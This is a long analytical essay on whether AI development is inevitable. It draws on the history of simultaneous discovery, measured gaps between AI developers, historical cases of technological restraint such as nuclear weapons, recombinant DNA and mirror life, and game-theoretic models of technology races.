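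A better test of replaceability would be a discoverer who told nobody, because everyone else would carry on as if the discovery had never happened. Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist, came close. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on Merton, notes that other scientists repeated many of his discoveries without knowing of them. In the early 1770s Cavendish found that the force between electric charges falls with the square of the distance, a law that Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published in 1785. By 1781 Cavendish had also found what is now called Ohm's law, which Georg Ohm published in 1827.

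Other scientists found both laws without Cavendish's help, one about 12 years after him and the other about 46. Far more people do science now, so such waits should be shorter today. Still, the example fits Merton's view that others would eventually make a genius's discoveries, but that it would take a considerable number of them to do it.

### Societies that never met

As further historical evidence, Mechanize cites civilisations that developed the same technologies without contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigated fields, street grids, currency and tax collectors. Some of this convergence is well established. People independently invented writing in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica, and farming in several parts of the world.

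The wheel, which Barnett and colleagues also list, is a poor example. Potters in ancient Mexico made small clay animals that rolled on wheels, so they understood the principle, but nobody in the Americas is known to have used a cart before Europeans arrived. The usual explanation is that they had no horses or oxen to pull one. The Incas even governed millions of people, with a road network, a census and a large bureaucracy, without wheeled vehicles, iron or writing in the ordinary sense. Their officials kept records on knotted cords.

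The Incas are a problem for Barnett and colleagues' claim that humanity was always going to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order. They allow that "specifics varied with local circumstances", and a cart is certainly less useful without an ox, but a European or Asian empire of that size would have had all three things the Incas lacked.

The dates are also far apart, since scribes in Mesopotamia were writing by about 3200 BC and writing in Mesoamerica appeared more than two thousand years later. Convergence over such long periods is good evidence that people eventually develop some technologies, but almost no evidence about whether one builder's withdrawal would delay a technology by a month or a generation.

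### The chance that nobody else succeeds

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price used probability to model simultaneous discovery. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) he imagined a thousand blindfolded people each reaching for one of a thousand apples on a tree, with the apples standing for discoveries and the people for scientists. He then used the Poisson distribution, a formula for how often rare and independent events happen. With an average of one hand per apple, it gives about 368 apples that nobody touches, 368 with one hand on them, 184 with two and 61 with three. Merton's counts of 179 discoveries made by two people and 51 made by three are close to the last two figures. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later fitted the same kind of model to a larger collection of 579 cases and got an average of about 0.8 discoverers per potential discovery.

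In this picture coincidences are common although nothing is inevitable. More than a third of the apples stay on the tree.

To apply the model to a builder, let *m* be the average number of other people who would independently succeed within the period that matters. The chance that none of them does is

*P*(nobody else) = e^(−*m*)

where e is about 2.718. If *m* is 1, the chance is e^(−1), or about 37%, so a builder who withdraws has better than a one in three chance of leaving the technology unbuilt for that period. With Simonton's 0.8 it is 45%. If *m* is 3, it falls to about 5%, which might still matter morally if the technology is dangerous enough.

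The length of the period matters because *m* grows with it. Suppose other people succeed at a steady rate of one every five years. A withdrawal then delays the technology by five years on average and has a 14% chance (e^(−2)) of delaying it by more than ten. At a rate of three every five years, the average delay is 20 months.

These figures hold only if the other builders' chances are independent of each other and the withdrawal changes none of them. They also depend on estimates of *m* from a patchy record. People often drop a project when they hear that somebody else has finished it, so histories leave out many who would have succeeded. The true *m* is therefore probably higher than the lists suggest, which favours the determinists.

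If competitors' successes depend on the same event, however, they are more likely to all fail. Suppose three others would succeed on average, but only because a single government decision makes six successes and none equally likely. The probability that nobody succeeds is then about 50%, instead of the 5% it would be if their successes were independent. This is a concern for AI, where most competitors depend on the same few chip makers. If one event could stop all the competitors, a long list of them is less reassuring to a builder who wants to be replaceable.

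Ogburn and Thomas listed only inventions that two or more people made independently, so their 148 cases can't show how common such inventions are. Historians also can't list the things that people could have invented but never did, though inventions that came late give some idea of what is missing. The Montgolfier brothers made their hot-air balloon of 1783 from cloth and paper and heated the air with a fire, and René Laennec's first stethoscope, in 1816, was a rolled-up sheaf of paper. People could probably have made either one centuries earlier.

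Barnett and colleagues say that technologies "routinely emerge soon after they become possible". Their example is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, about two years after they estimate that enough computing power became available. But they could use GPT-4 as an example only because somebody built it. To find out how often technologies emerge this quickly, they would also need to count those that became possible but that nobody built soon afterwards.

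### How closely AI developers follow each other

Several organisations measure how far apart AI developers are, so there is less need to guess from history. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155, with overlapping margins of error. Epoch AI then equated a gap of eight points with about four months, so these four companies were within weeks of each other.

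More of the research concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that they trailed the best closed models by 3.5 months on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It counted a model as having caught up once the difference in scores was no longer statistically significant. The lag varied a lot. The Chinese company DeepSeek took about 14 months to match GPT-4 with an open model, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model at the time. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis in May 2026, it found an average lag of four months since January, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as widening slightly.

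The most recent figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026). For each open model, Raschka looked up when a public closed model had first reached the same score. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November and 93 days behind a month later. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

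In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) had extended a trend line in June that showed the gap reaching zero on that same day, 3 December 2026. He didn't believe the forecast, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months.

The headline numbers probably understate how far the followers lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. However, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months from data on how long a task AI can complete, which is close to Epoch AI's average. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which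 case their true lead is longer than any of these figures.

Even ten months is short by the standards of Merton's list. There are also many possible replacements. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, compares three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China.

### Imitators and replacements

A short lag is evidence for replaceability only if the follower would have been about as quick without anyone to follow. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, in 2017, and companies everywhere have built on it since. Sometimes followers don't even need the details. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, without fully explaining how it was trained. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, 130 days later, which is the lag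 Raschka gives, but by then everyone knew that the approach worked.

Followers can also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. When DeepSeek developed R1, it compared distillation with reinforcement learning, using two models with 32 billion parameters each. The model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for correct answers, solved 47% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition. The model trained on R1's worked solutions solved 73%. These results show how valuable a stronger model's answers can be, but not how much any company has gained from a competitor's model, because both experiments took place inside one company.

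Suppose a follower needs three months to match each new model when it can learn from that model, but would need a year on its own. The measured gap will be three months for as long as the leader keeps going, and the longer delay will be observable only if the leader stops.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, make this point about a slowdown by American companies. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic computing power, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. They would like to know how large the gap would become if the American companies slowed down. In their view distillation deserves particular attention, because its influence is plausibly large and it is relatively easy to stop.

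Better evidence may come soon. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. If the gap grows that much, it will suggest that the followers were relying on the leaders, though it will be hard to separate the effect of losing the outputs of American models from that of losing American chips.

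How much this dependence matters varies with who might stop. If one leading company withdrew, its closest rivals would reach the same point within weeks or a few months, and followers could distil those rivals' models instead. The measurements therefore give some support to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's claim that others would build AI "nearly as fast", at least if only one company stopped.

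Simultaneous discovery and rapid imitation give much less support to the claim that followers would quickly overtake the leading companies if those companies all slowed down together. The followers could still catch up with models that were already public. To go further, they would need to do their own research with their own chips, and no one has measured how fast they would do this.

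## Technologies that were refused, delayed or abandoned

Historians can't list everything that people failed to invent, but they can study cases of restraint, in which people chose to refuse, delay or abandon a feasible technology that someone had reason to want. This excludes machines that people didn't build because they wouldn't have worked or no one would have bought them.

### Three collections of cases

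Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that the world "barely pursues any technologies". Most possible machines are useless, but Grace lists valuable technologies that people have slowed over safety or ethical concerns, such as fracking, genetically modified food and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Progress can be slow even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

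Grace calls the entries on the list guesses and doesn't try to count the technologies that people tried and failed to slow. AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, then looked for better-documented examples through its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project covers cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because it would harm others. This definition excludes worthless inventions and decisions made purely out of self-interest. The researchers brainstorm candidates, choose a promising one and answer a standard set of questions about it. They describe no safeguard against choosing the cases that best fit their hopes.

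AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three investigated cases (geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers) and eleven plausible ones that have not been investigated. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) considers uncertainty about who would have gained the biggest reason to doubt that the three investigated cases show strong resistance to temptation. For example, cooling the planet by geoengineering might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, but the benefits would be spread across the world.

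In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives a wider range of examples, including radioactive "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. He has about 160 possible cases and warns that many need much more analysis. Some already look doubtful. He says electric cars lost ground in the early twentieth century because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but electric cars also had a short range. He credits Japan's Tokugawa shoguns with a 250-year ban on firearms, but many historians say the shoguns restricted guns without abolishing them.

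Maas thinks such lists are probably too short, because people forget weapons that were designed but never built, and tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. He is probably right, but the lists may also leave out failed attempts at restraint. A fairer test would start with a list drawn up before the outcome was known. Analysts in the early 1960s made several such lists when they were trying to predict which countries would build nuclear weapons.

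### Forecasts of a world full of nuclear powers

In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). There are now nine, with an estimated 12,187 warheads between them, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026).

Kennedy's fear was common at the time. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, found that the overwhelming majority of both secret and academic studies before 1964 treated the spread of the bomb as inevitable. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that no country had yet "resisted the temptation" to make atomic weapons once it could. Yusuf attributes the error partly to analysts who looked at what countries could build and neglected what they wanted. Analysts also expected the Soviet bomb too late. Five days before the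 first Soviet test in August 1949, American intelligence still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

In 1962 Leonard Beaton and John Maddox listed ten countries and estimated when each could have a bomb, from Canada in 1957 to Australia in 1971. China, India and Israel built one. The other seven (Canada, West Germany, Italy, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland and Australia) did not, and still have none of their own more than fifty years after the last of those dates. By this estimate, Healey was already wrong when he wrote, because Canada had been able to build a bomb for three years.

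Other lists show a similar pattern. In 1963 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons, and four of them built them: China, India, Israel and South Africa. In 1966 Beaton, by then a pessimist, named eight that might do so between 1975 and 1985. Only Pakistan and South Africa ever did.

Five of the seven abstainers on the 1962 list were American allies. Their restraint is less impressive because they could rely on the American bomb instead of building their own. Yusuf describes a 1960 intelligence estimate that predicted European countries would hold back as long as they could believe in American protection.

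Sweden belonged to no alliance. Its military began nuclear weapons research in 1945, and by the 1950s senior officers wanted the weapons for use against a Soviet invasion. The country had uranium, good engineers and a reactor programme. But the governing Social Democrats were divided, their women's federation campaigned against the bomb, and building it would have taken money from aircraft and other conventional arms. The government put off the decision for years, then signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports former US Air Force secretary Thomas Reed's view that the Swedish and Swiss programmes stopped "in their infancy" because of cost. Cost did matter, but after two decades of research Sweden's programme was not in its infancy. Some historians add that Swedish planners privately expected American help in a war, so even Sweden may have had a partial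 substitute for its own nuclear weapons.

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and given them all up. It built six bombs, dismantled them around 1990, and announced this in 1993. International inspectors later checked the production records and the uranium. The government had feared Soviet-backed forces in Angola, and that threat faded when Cuban troops went home. White leaders who were about to lose power may also have wanted to keep the weapons from their successors.

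Maas estimates that governments undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, but Brookings notes that outside powers used force or diplomacy to make Iraq, Libya and Syria stop. This restraint is not secure. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that a conference to review the treaty ended in deadlock in May 2026, as it had in 2015 and 2022. That September, the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 9/1/26* (2026) reported a survey in which most South Koreans wanted their country to have nuclear weapons.

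All of these countries were deciding whether to copy a weapon that the United States had already built and used. Their restraint shows that a powerful technology doesn't have to spread to everyone who can make it, but it can't show that the world could have avoided the bomb. Kennedy also qualified his forecast with the words "unless we are successful". The forecast may have failed partly because governments took it seriously and acted, which is the kind of influence people deny when they call a technology inevitable.

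### A ban without inspectors

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons for attack. His advisers thought germs were unreliable on a battlefield, the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter attacks, and poorer countries might learn from a well-publicised American programme how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, but it provides for no routine inspections.

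The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place under Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical company. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had broken the treaty. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too.

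This case best supports builders' argument that rivals will carry on in secret. The United States stopped, and the Soviet Union exploited its restraint. But the United States did not suffer for having stopped, because its security didn't depend on matching Soviet biological weapons. A country can tolerate some cheating by a rival if the forbidden weapon adds little to what both sides already have, but the lack of inspectors is much more serious if the weapon would decide a war.

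### Biologists who stopped, and one who did not

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. After colleagues objected, he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain kinds of work until they understood the risks.

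As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. The moratorium lasted about seven months, until some 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to how dangerous each experiment seemed. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as fears eased. Competition was already straining the rules in 1977, when researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, trying to be first to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the institutes had not yet certified.

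The moratorium was relatively easy to arrange because the people who stopped were the same people who wanted the technique, there were few of them, and they depended on the same funders. They also expected to start again soon, and the moratorium only delayed their work.

Nobody has shown evidence of a cloned child, although a few fertility doctors and a religious sect said they would clone people. The birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996 showed that a mammal could be cloned from an adult cell, and a Chinese team announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Dozens of countries ban human cloning, but there is no binding world treaty, and the United States has no federal law against it. Most cloned animals die before birth or soon after, so a doctor who tried to clone a human would be taking terrible risks for parents who usually have other ways to have a child.

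Scientists can also edit an embryo's genes so that the child will pass the changes on. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. He was trying to make them resistant to HIV, which their father had. Doctors could already prevent a father from passing on the virus by washing his sperm before fertilisation. A third edited child was born later. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

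One determined scientist was therefore enough to break the restraint. But most of the field condemned him rather than rushing to follow, which suggests that other researchers had not just been waiting for someone to go first. Grace cites human genetic modification as a technology that countries barely pursue, even though it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it.

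That may be changing. By the end of 2025 at least two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, had announced that they would research ways to edit embryos, although three professional societies for gene and cell therapy had called in May for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Congress still bars the Food and Drug Administration, as it has since 2015, from considering applications to try such editing in patients.

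Mirror life is the most recent case. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Every known organism uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody make one and that funders not support attempts to do so. Some of them, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards mirror cells themselves.

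Scientists then met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 and discussed which preliminary research to restrict. Chemists can make mirror-image molecules one at a time, and these may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The 38 authors wanted that work to continue. But some steps, such as building a mirror version of cells' protein-making machinery, would help both these chemists and anyone trying to make a living mirror cell.

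"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life", published in 2024, estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Nobody can build one yet, so two years of restraint is weak evidence that people would refuse to do so once they could. The objections did come unusually early, before any companies, careers or armies depended on the technology.

### Airliners and power stations

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build a supersonic airliner, and Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. An American rival, the Boeing 2707, never flew because Congress stopped paying for it in 1971 after a campaign against its noise, pollution and cost. Two years later the United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land, which closed most of the routes where a supersonic airliner might have made money.

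It is hard to tell how much of this was restraint. Concorde burned a lot of fuel to carry about a hundred people, and airlines could make more money with slower jumbo jets. But the ban on sonic booms was one reason the business looked so poor. No airline has offered supersonic flights since 2003. In June 2025 President Donald Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban, and several companies are working on new aircraft, so this may turn out to be a long delay.

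Opponents of nuclear power faced a larger industry. AI Impacts dates the resistance from 1964, when an American utility gave up on a planned plant at Bodega Bay, California. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster. Germany decided on its final phase-out in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, and closed its last three reactors in 2023. France kept building reactors and gets most of its electricity from them.

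AI Impacts estimates that holding back nuclear power has led to losses of $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year. Countries that did without reactors burned more coal and gas, which pollute the air. Korzekwa says safety oversight made nuclear plants in the United States ten times as expensive to build.

Korzekwa also describes how restricting the use of a technology can slow its development. Until about 1970, nuclear plants, like most new products, got cheaper as companies built more of them. Then regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants and made small experiments with new designs harder. Engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build reactors cheaply and safely, and the high costs became another reason not to build them. Some countries have since reversed their policies. Belgium, for example, repealed its nuclear phase-out law in 2025.

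### The cases side by side

| Technology | Who wanted it | What stopped or slowed it | Substitute | Could others check? | How long restraint has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, Sweden | Military leaders | Cost, party politics, the NPT | Partial: conventional forces, hope of American help | Yes, by inspecting nuclear material | Since the 1960s |
| Nuclear weapons, South Africa | The apartheid government | A fading threat, a coming change of power | None, but less need | Yes, with the government's help | Since about 1990, after six bombs |
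| Biological weapons | American and Soviet militaries | Doubts about their use, the 1972 convention | Nuclear weapons | Hardly | United States since 1969; the Soviet Union cheated |
| Human cloning | A few doctors and would-be parents | National bans, danger to the child | Other fertility treatment | Partly | Since the 1990s |
| Heritable gene editing | He Jiankui, later some start-ups | Laws, funding rules, professional disgrace | Testing and selecting embryos, for most inherited diseases | Partly | Broken in 2018, then largely restored |
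| Recombinant DNA | The scientists who paused it | A voluntary moratorium | None | Informally, in a small field | About seven months |
| Supersonic airliners | Governments and aircraft makers | Noise rules, fuel costs | Slower jets | Yes, by ear | No passenger flights since 2003 |
| Nuclear power | Utilities and governments | Public opposition, regulation, accidents | Coal, gas, later wind and solar | Yes | Italy since 1990, Germany since 2023 |
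| Mirror life | Some synthetic biologists | Warnings from scientists in the field | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Not easily | Since 2024, before anyone could build it |

Being able to check compliance seems to matter less than one might expect. Cloning has stayed off limits with little monitoring, while many countries built nuclear power stations even though these are easy to see. Checking matters most when each side fears what the other would gain by cheating, as with weapons.

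### Whether restraint works only when it is easy

Barnett and colleagues give three replies to cases like these. First, they say people can restrain a technology if a substitute works about as well and costs about as much, so they don't count nuclear power as a counterexample. Second, they say people can hold back if the advantage would be slow to arrive. They argue that human cloning would take decades or even centuries to make a country more competitive, and that it has been feasible for only about one generation. Third, they say restraint only delays a technology, as barriers delay the stream in their analogy.

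Barnett and colleagues support this with their own examples of failed controls. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored the printing press but couldn't stop Protestantism from growing. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption, but the effort collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. In these examples, a few governments tried to control something that already existed and that many people could copy cheaply. They are a warning to anyone who relies on export controls, but they are weaker evidence about whether all the main builders could agree not to build something in the first place. Barnett and colleagues also chose these examples because the controls failed, so they have the same selection problem as Grace's list.

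The claim about substitutes fits the table well, since most of the lasting cases had at least a partial substitute. Recombinant DNA had none, and biologists went back to it within a year. The claim about slow advantages fits cloning and gene editing, because an edited baby can't contribute to the economy for about twenty years.

Nuclear weapons are harder to explain this way, and Barnett and colleagues call them the better test because nothing else is as powerful. They point out that many countries built and stockpiled them anyway. But nine is a small share of the countries that could have done so, and seven of the ten on Beaton and Maddox's list declined. A defender could reply, correctly, that a bomb would not have given Italy or Canada an overwhelming advantage because the Americans already protected them. But that protection was a political decision. American diplomats changed what a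 bomb was worth to other countries by offering guarantees, negotiating a treaty and threatening to withdraw support.

How much advantage a technology gives therefore depends partly on policy. Barnett and colleagues treat the advantage as a fact about the technology that determines what people will do. If governments can reduce it by offering protection, sharing benefits or punishing whoever goes ahead, a technology that looks irresistible today might be resistible under other arrangements. Such arrangements may not be available for AI. The United States could protect Italy with weapons it already had, but it is less clear what a country would offer its rivals in exchange for not building the most capable AI.

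Maas, who is sympathetic to restraint, also doubts that the record transfers easily to AI. In his Verfassungsblog essay, he writes that states and institutions found it easier to drop a project unilaterally when success was distant and uncertain, there was nothing profitable to sell along the way, and a single institution controlled the work. Several companies are developing AI, and they earn money at each stage. Korzekwa adds that inspectors can recognise a nuclear power station under construction, but may struggle to tell whether a data centre is training an AI model or updating a search engine.

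One reply is that restraint only delays a technology. No case can refute this, because the reply includes no date by which the technology must be built. But anyone who makes it concedes a lot, since a parliament that could delay a dangerous technology for fifty years would have little reason to mind that it could not delay it forever.

### Building a better substitute

Drago accepts that a technology many people want will often arrive, but argues that people can change which technologies arrive first. This is usually called differential technological development, and it means speeding up safer or protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. He adds that people can build stronger defenses without first building stronger weapons.

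Drago's main example is renewable energy. For a long time fossil fuels had no good substitute. Governments and investors who worried about the climate subsidised solar and wind power while they were still too expensive, and costs fell as manufacturers built more, until they could compete. Drago says renewables now supply close to half of electricity. The worldwide share was nearer a third in 2025, but wind and solar had supplied a negligible amount a generation earlier.

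If restraint works where there is a good substitute, as Mechanize argues, people who want restraint can try to create one. In AI, Drago wants talented engineers to build tools that make workers more productive, powerful systems for narrow scientific problems, and personal AIs that answer only to their users. He thinks these could compete with systems that replace workers, because they would have far more potential customers and their makers could learn faster from selling to millions of people than from slow contracts with large firms.

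One weakness of the comparison is that solar power only had to become cheap, because a factory owner doesn't care whether electricity comes from coal or the sun. An employer who wants to stop paying wages would prefer full automation unless augmenting tools were better by enough to justify the wages, or governments made up the difference through taxes or regulation. Drago concedes that both visions are speculative and that he can't guarantee success. The switch to renewable energy has also been slow, and people still burn enormous amounts of coal.

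He also thinks the opportunity may close. Ordinary people can support a market for augmenting tools only while they have wages to spend. If companies automate enough jobs first, he warns, augmentation could end up like nuclear power, which was once feasible but is now too expensive compared with the alternatives. By his own account, the order in which technologies arrive could have permanent effects, even if people eventually develop them all.

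### When delay is worth having

Grace suspects that people who think about AI risk often treat any limited obstacle as if it were no obstacle at all: if they can't stop AI for ever, they conclude that they can't usefully slow it. A rough calculation shows what this leaves out. Suppose that delaying a technology by *D* years costs *b* lives a year, because its benefits come later, and that the delay lowers the probability of a disaster that would kill *L* people from *p* to *q*. On average the delay saves lives if

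(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *D* × *b*

If the technology would save a million lives a year and the disaster would kill a billion people, a five-year delay has to lower the probability of disaster by more than half a percentage point to save more lives than it loses, on average. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on whether anyone can achieve such a reduction in five years.

A delay reduces the danger only if somebody uses the time. Berg and his colleagues used their delay to work out precautions, including weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. Research on geoengineering shows how a delay can be wasted. Korzekwa reports that opponents object to experiments because nobody has shown the technique to be safe, but without experiments nobody can find out whether it is. A delay by a single builder may also achieve little if its rivals carry on.

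The harm done by waiting also varies greatly. Deliberately infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month, which Korzekwa estimates would have saved many thousands of lives. People would lose very little by delaying mirror bacteria, because chemists can already make many of the useful molecules without creating anything that can reproduce.

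## Formal models of races, and how a belief in inevitability can fulfil itself

A builder deciding whether to hold back has to guess what its rivals will do, while they guess what it will do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such decisions, can distinguish races that happen whatever anyone believes from races that happen only because people expect them. It can't predict whether a particular race will happen.

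### Two games that differ by one number

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to race to build a dangerous technology or hold back. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both hold back, but only 1 if both race. A country that holds back while the other races gets 0. The payoff for racing alone is not yet specified.

| | The other country holds | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold | 4 | 0 |
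| We race | 5 in the first game, 3 in the second | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other country holds. Holding then pays 4*p* on average. In the first game, racing pays

5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*

which is always 1 more than holding. A country should race even if it is certain that the other will hold, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

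In the second game racing alone pays only 3, perhaps because the technology endangers whoever has it. Racing now pays

3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*

and holding is better if 4*p* is more than 1 + 2*p*, which means if *p* is above one half. A country that puts the chance at 60% expects 2.4 from holding and 2.2 from racing, so it should hold. At 40% it expects 1.6 and 1.8, so it should race. This game is a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them can run off and catch a hare.

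In the stag hunt, countries race because they expect each other to. Two countries with the same technology and the same preferences could hold for decades or race tomorrow, depending on what each expects. If enough officials announce that nobody can stop the race, *p* falls below one half on both sides and both countries race, as the officials predicted. This is the simplest form of Fisher and Severini's suggestion that expecting a technology creates pressure to build it first.

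The belief can be reasonable, and a country with good evidence that its rival has started should race in the second game too. But a mistaken belief leads a country to race just as a true one does. The Allied scientists who feared a German atomic bomb, for example, were wrong about how close Germany was to building one.

"They will build it whatever we do" is therefore true of each country in the prisoner's dilemma but false in the stag hunt. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, the race is not inevitable in Beardsley's sense, because the two governments could agree on penalties that make racing alone worth less than 4. Dafoe's mechanism, in which competition forces technologies on societies, also works only if rivals cannot agree.

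### Trading safety for speed

The best-known model of an AI race gives teams no option to stay out of it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

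A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, the losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and that one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it was going to win one time in *n* anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams are in equilibrium, with no reason to change, when the gain equals the cost:

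*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving their enmity removes the danger. With five teams at maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 80%, because each team wins less often and so has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information can make disaster more likely. For two teams with maximum enmity and *μ* = 2, their formulas give a chance of disaster of zero if neither team knows either one's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. With full information, the leading team sets its safety at its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, so a team that knows it is only slightly ahead takes enormous risks to stay ahead.

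Sometimes, though, adding teams makes disaster less likely. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At *μ* = 10 and maximum enmity, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%. And when both enmity and *μ* are low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

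No team in this model can decide not to build, so the model assumes inevitability and can't be evidence for it. But it counts against the claim that one more builder changes nothing, because adding a third team to the first example raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, even though somebody builds the AI either way.

### Models in which builders can stop

Later researchers studied races that unfold over time. *To regulate or not* (2019) models developers who take many steps towards a goal, where those who skip precautions move faster and save the cost of them. It treats races that can be won soon separately from those that take longer. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put pairs of people in a similar position. They chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end, and unsafe choices increased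 their personal risk up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. What their opponent did, how they had begun and the fear of falling behind all pushed people towards unsafe choices, so their willingness to take risks only partly explained their behaviour.

In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms push a technology forward, and each can stop for good at any time. The further the leader goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out slowly enough, racing until disaster strikes can also be an equilibrium, because a firm that stops first falls behind before its rival notices.

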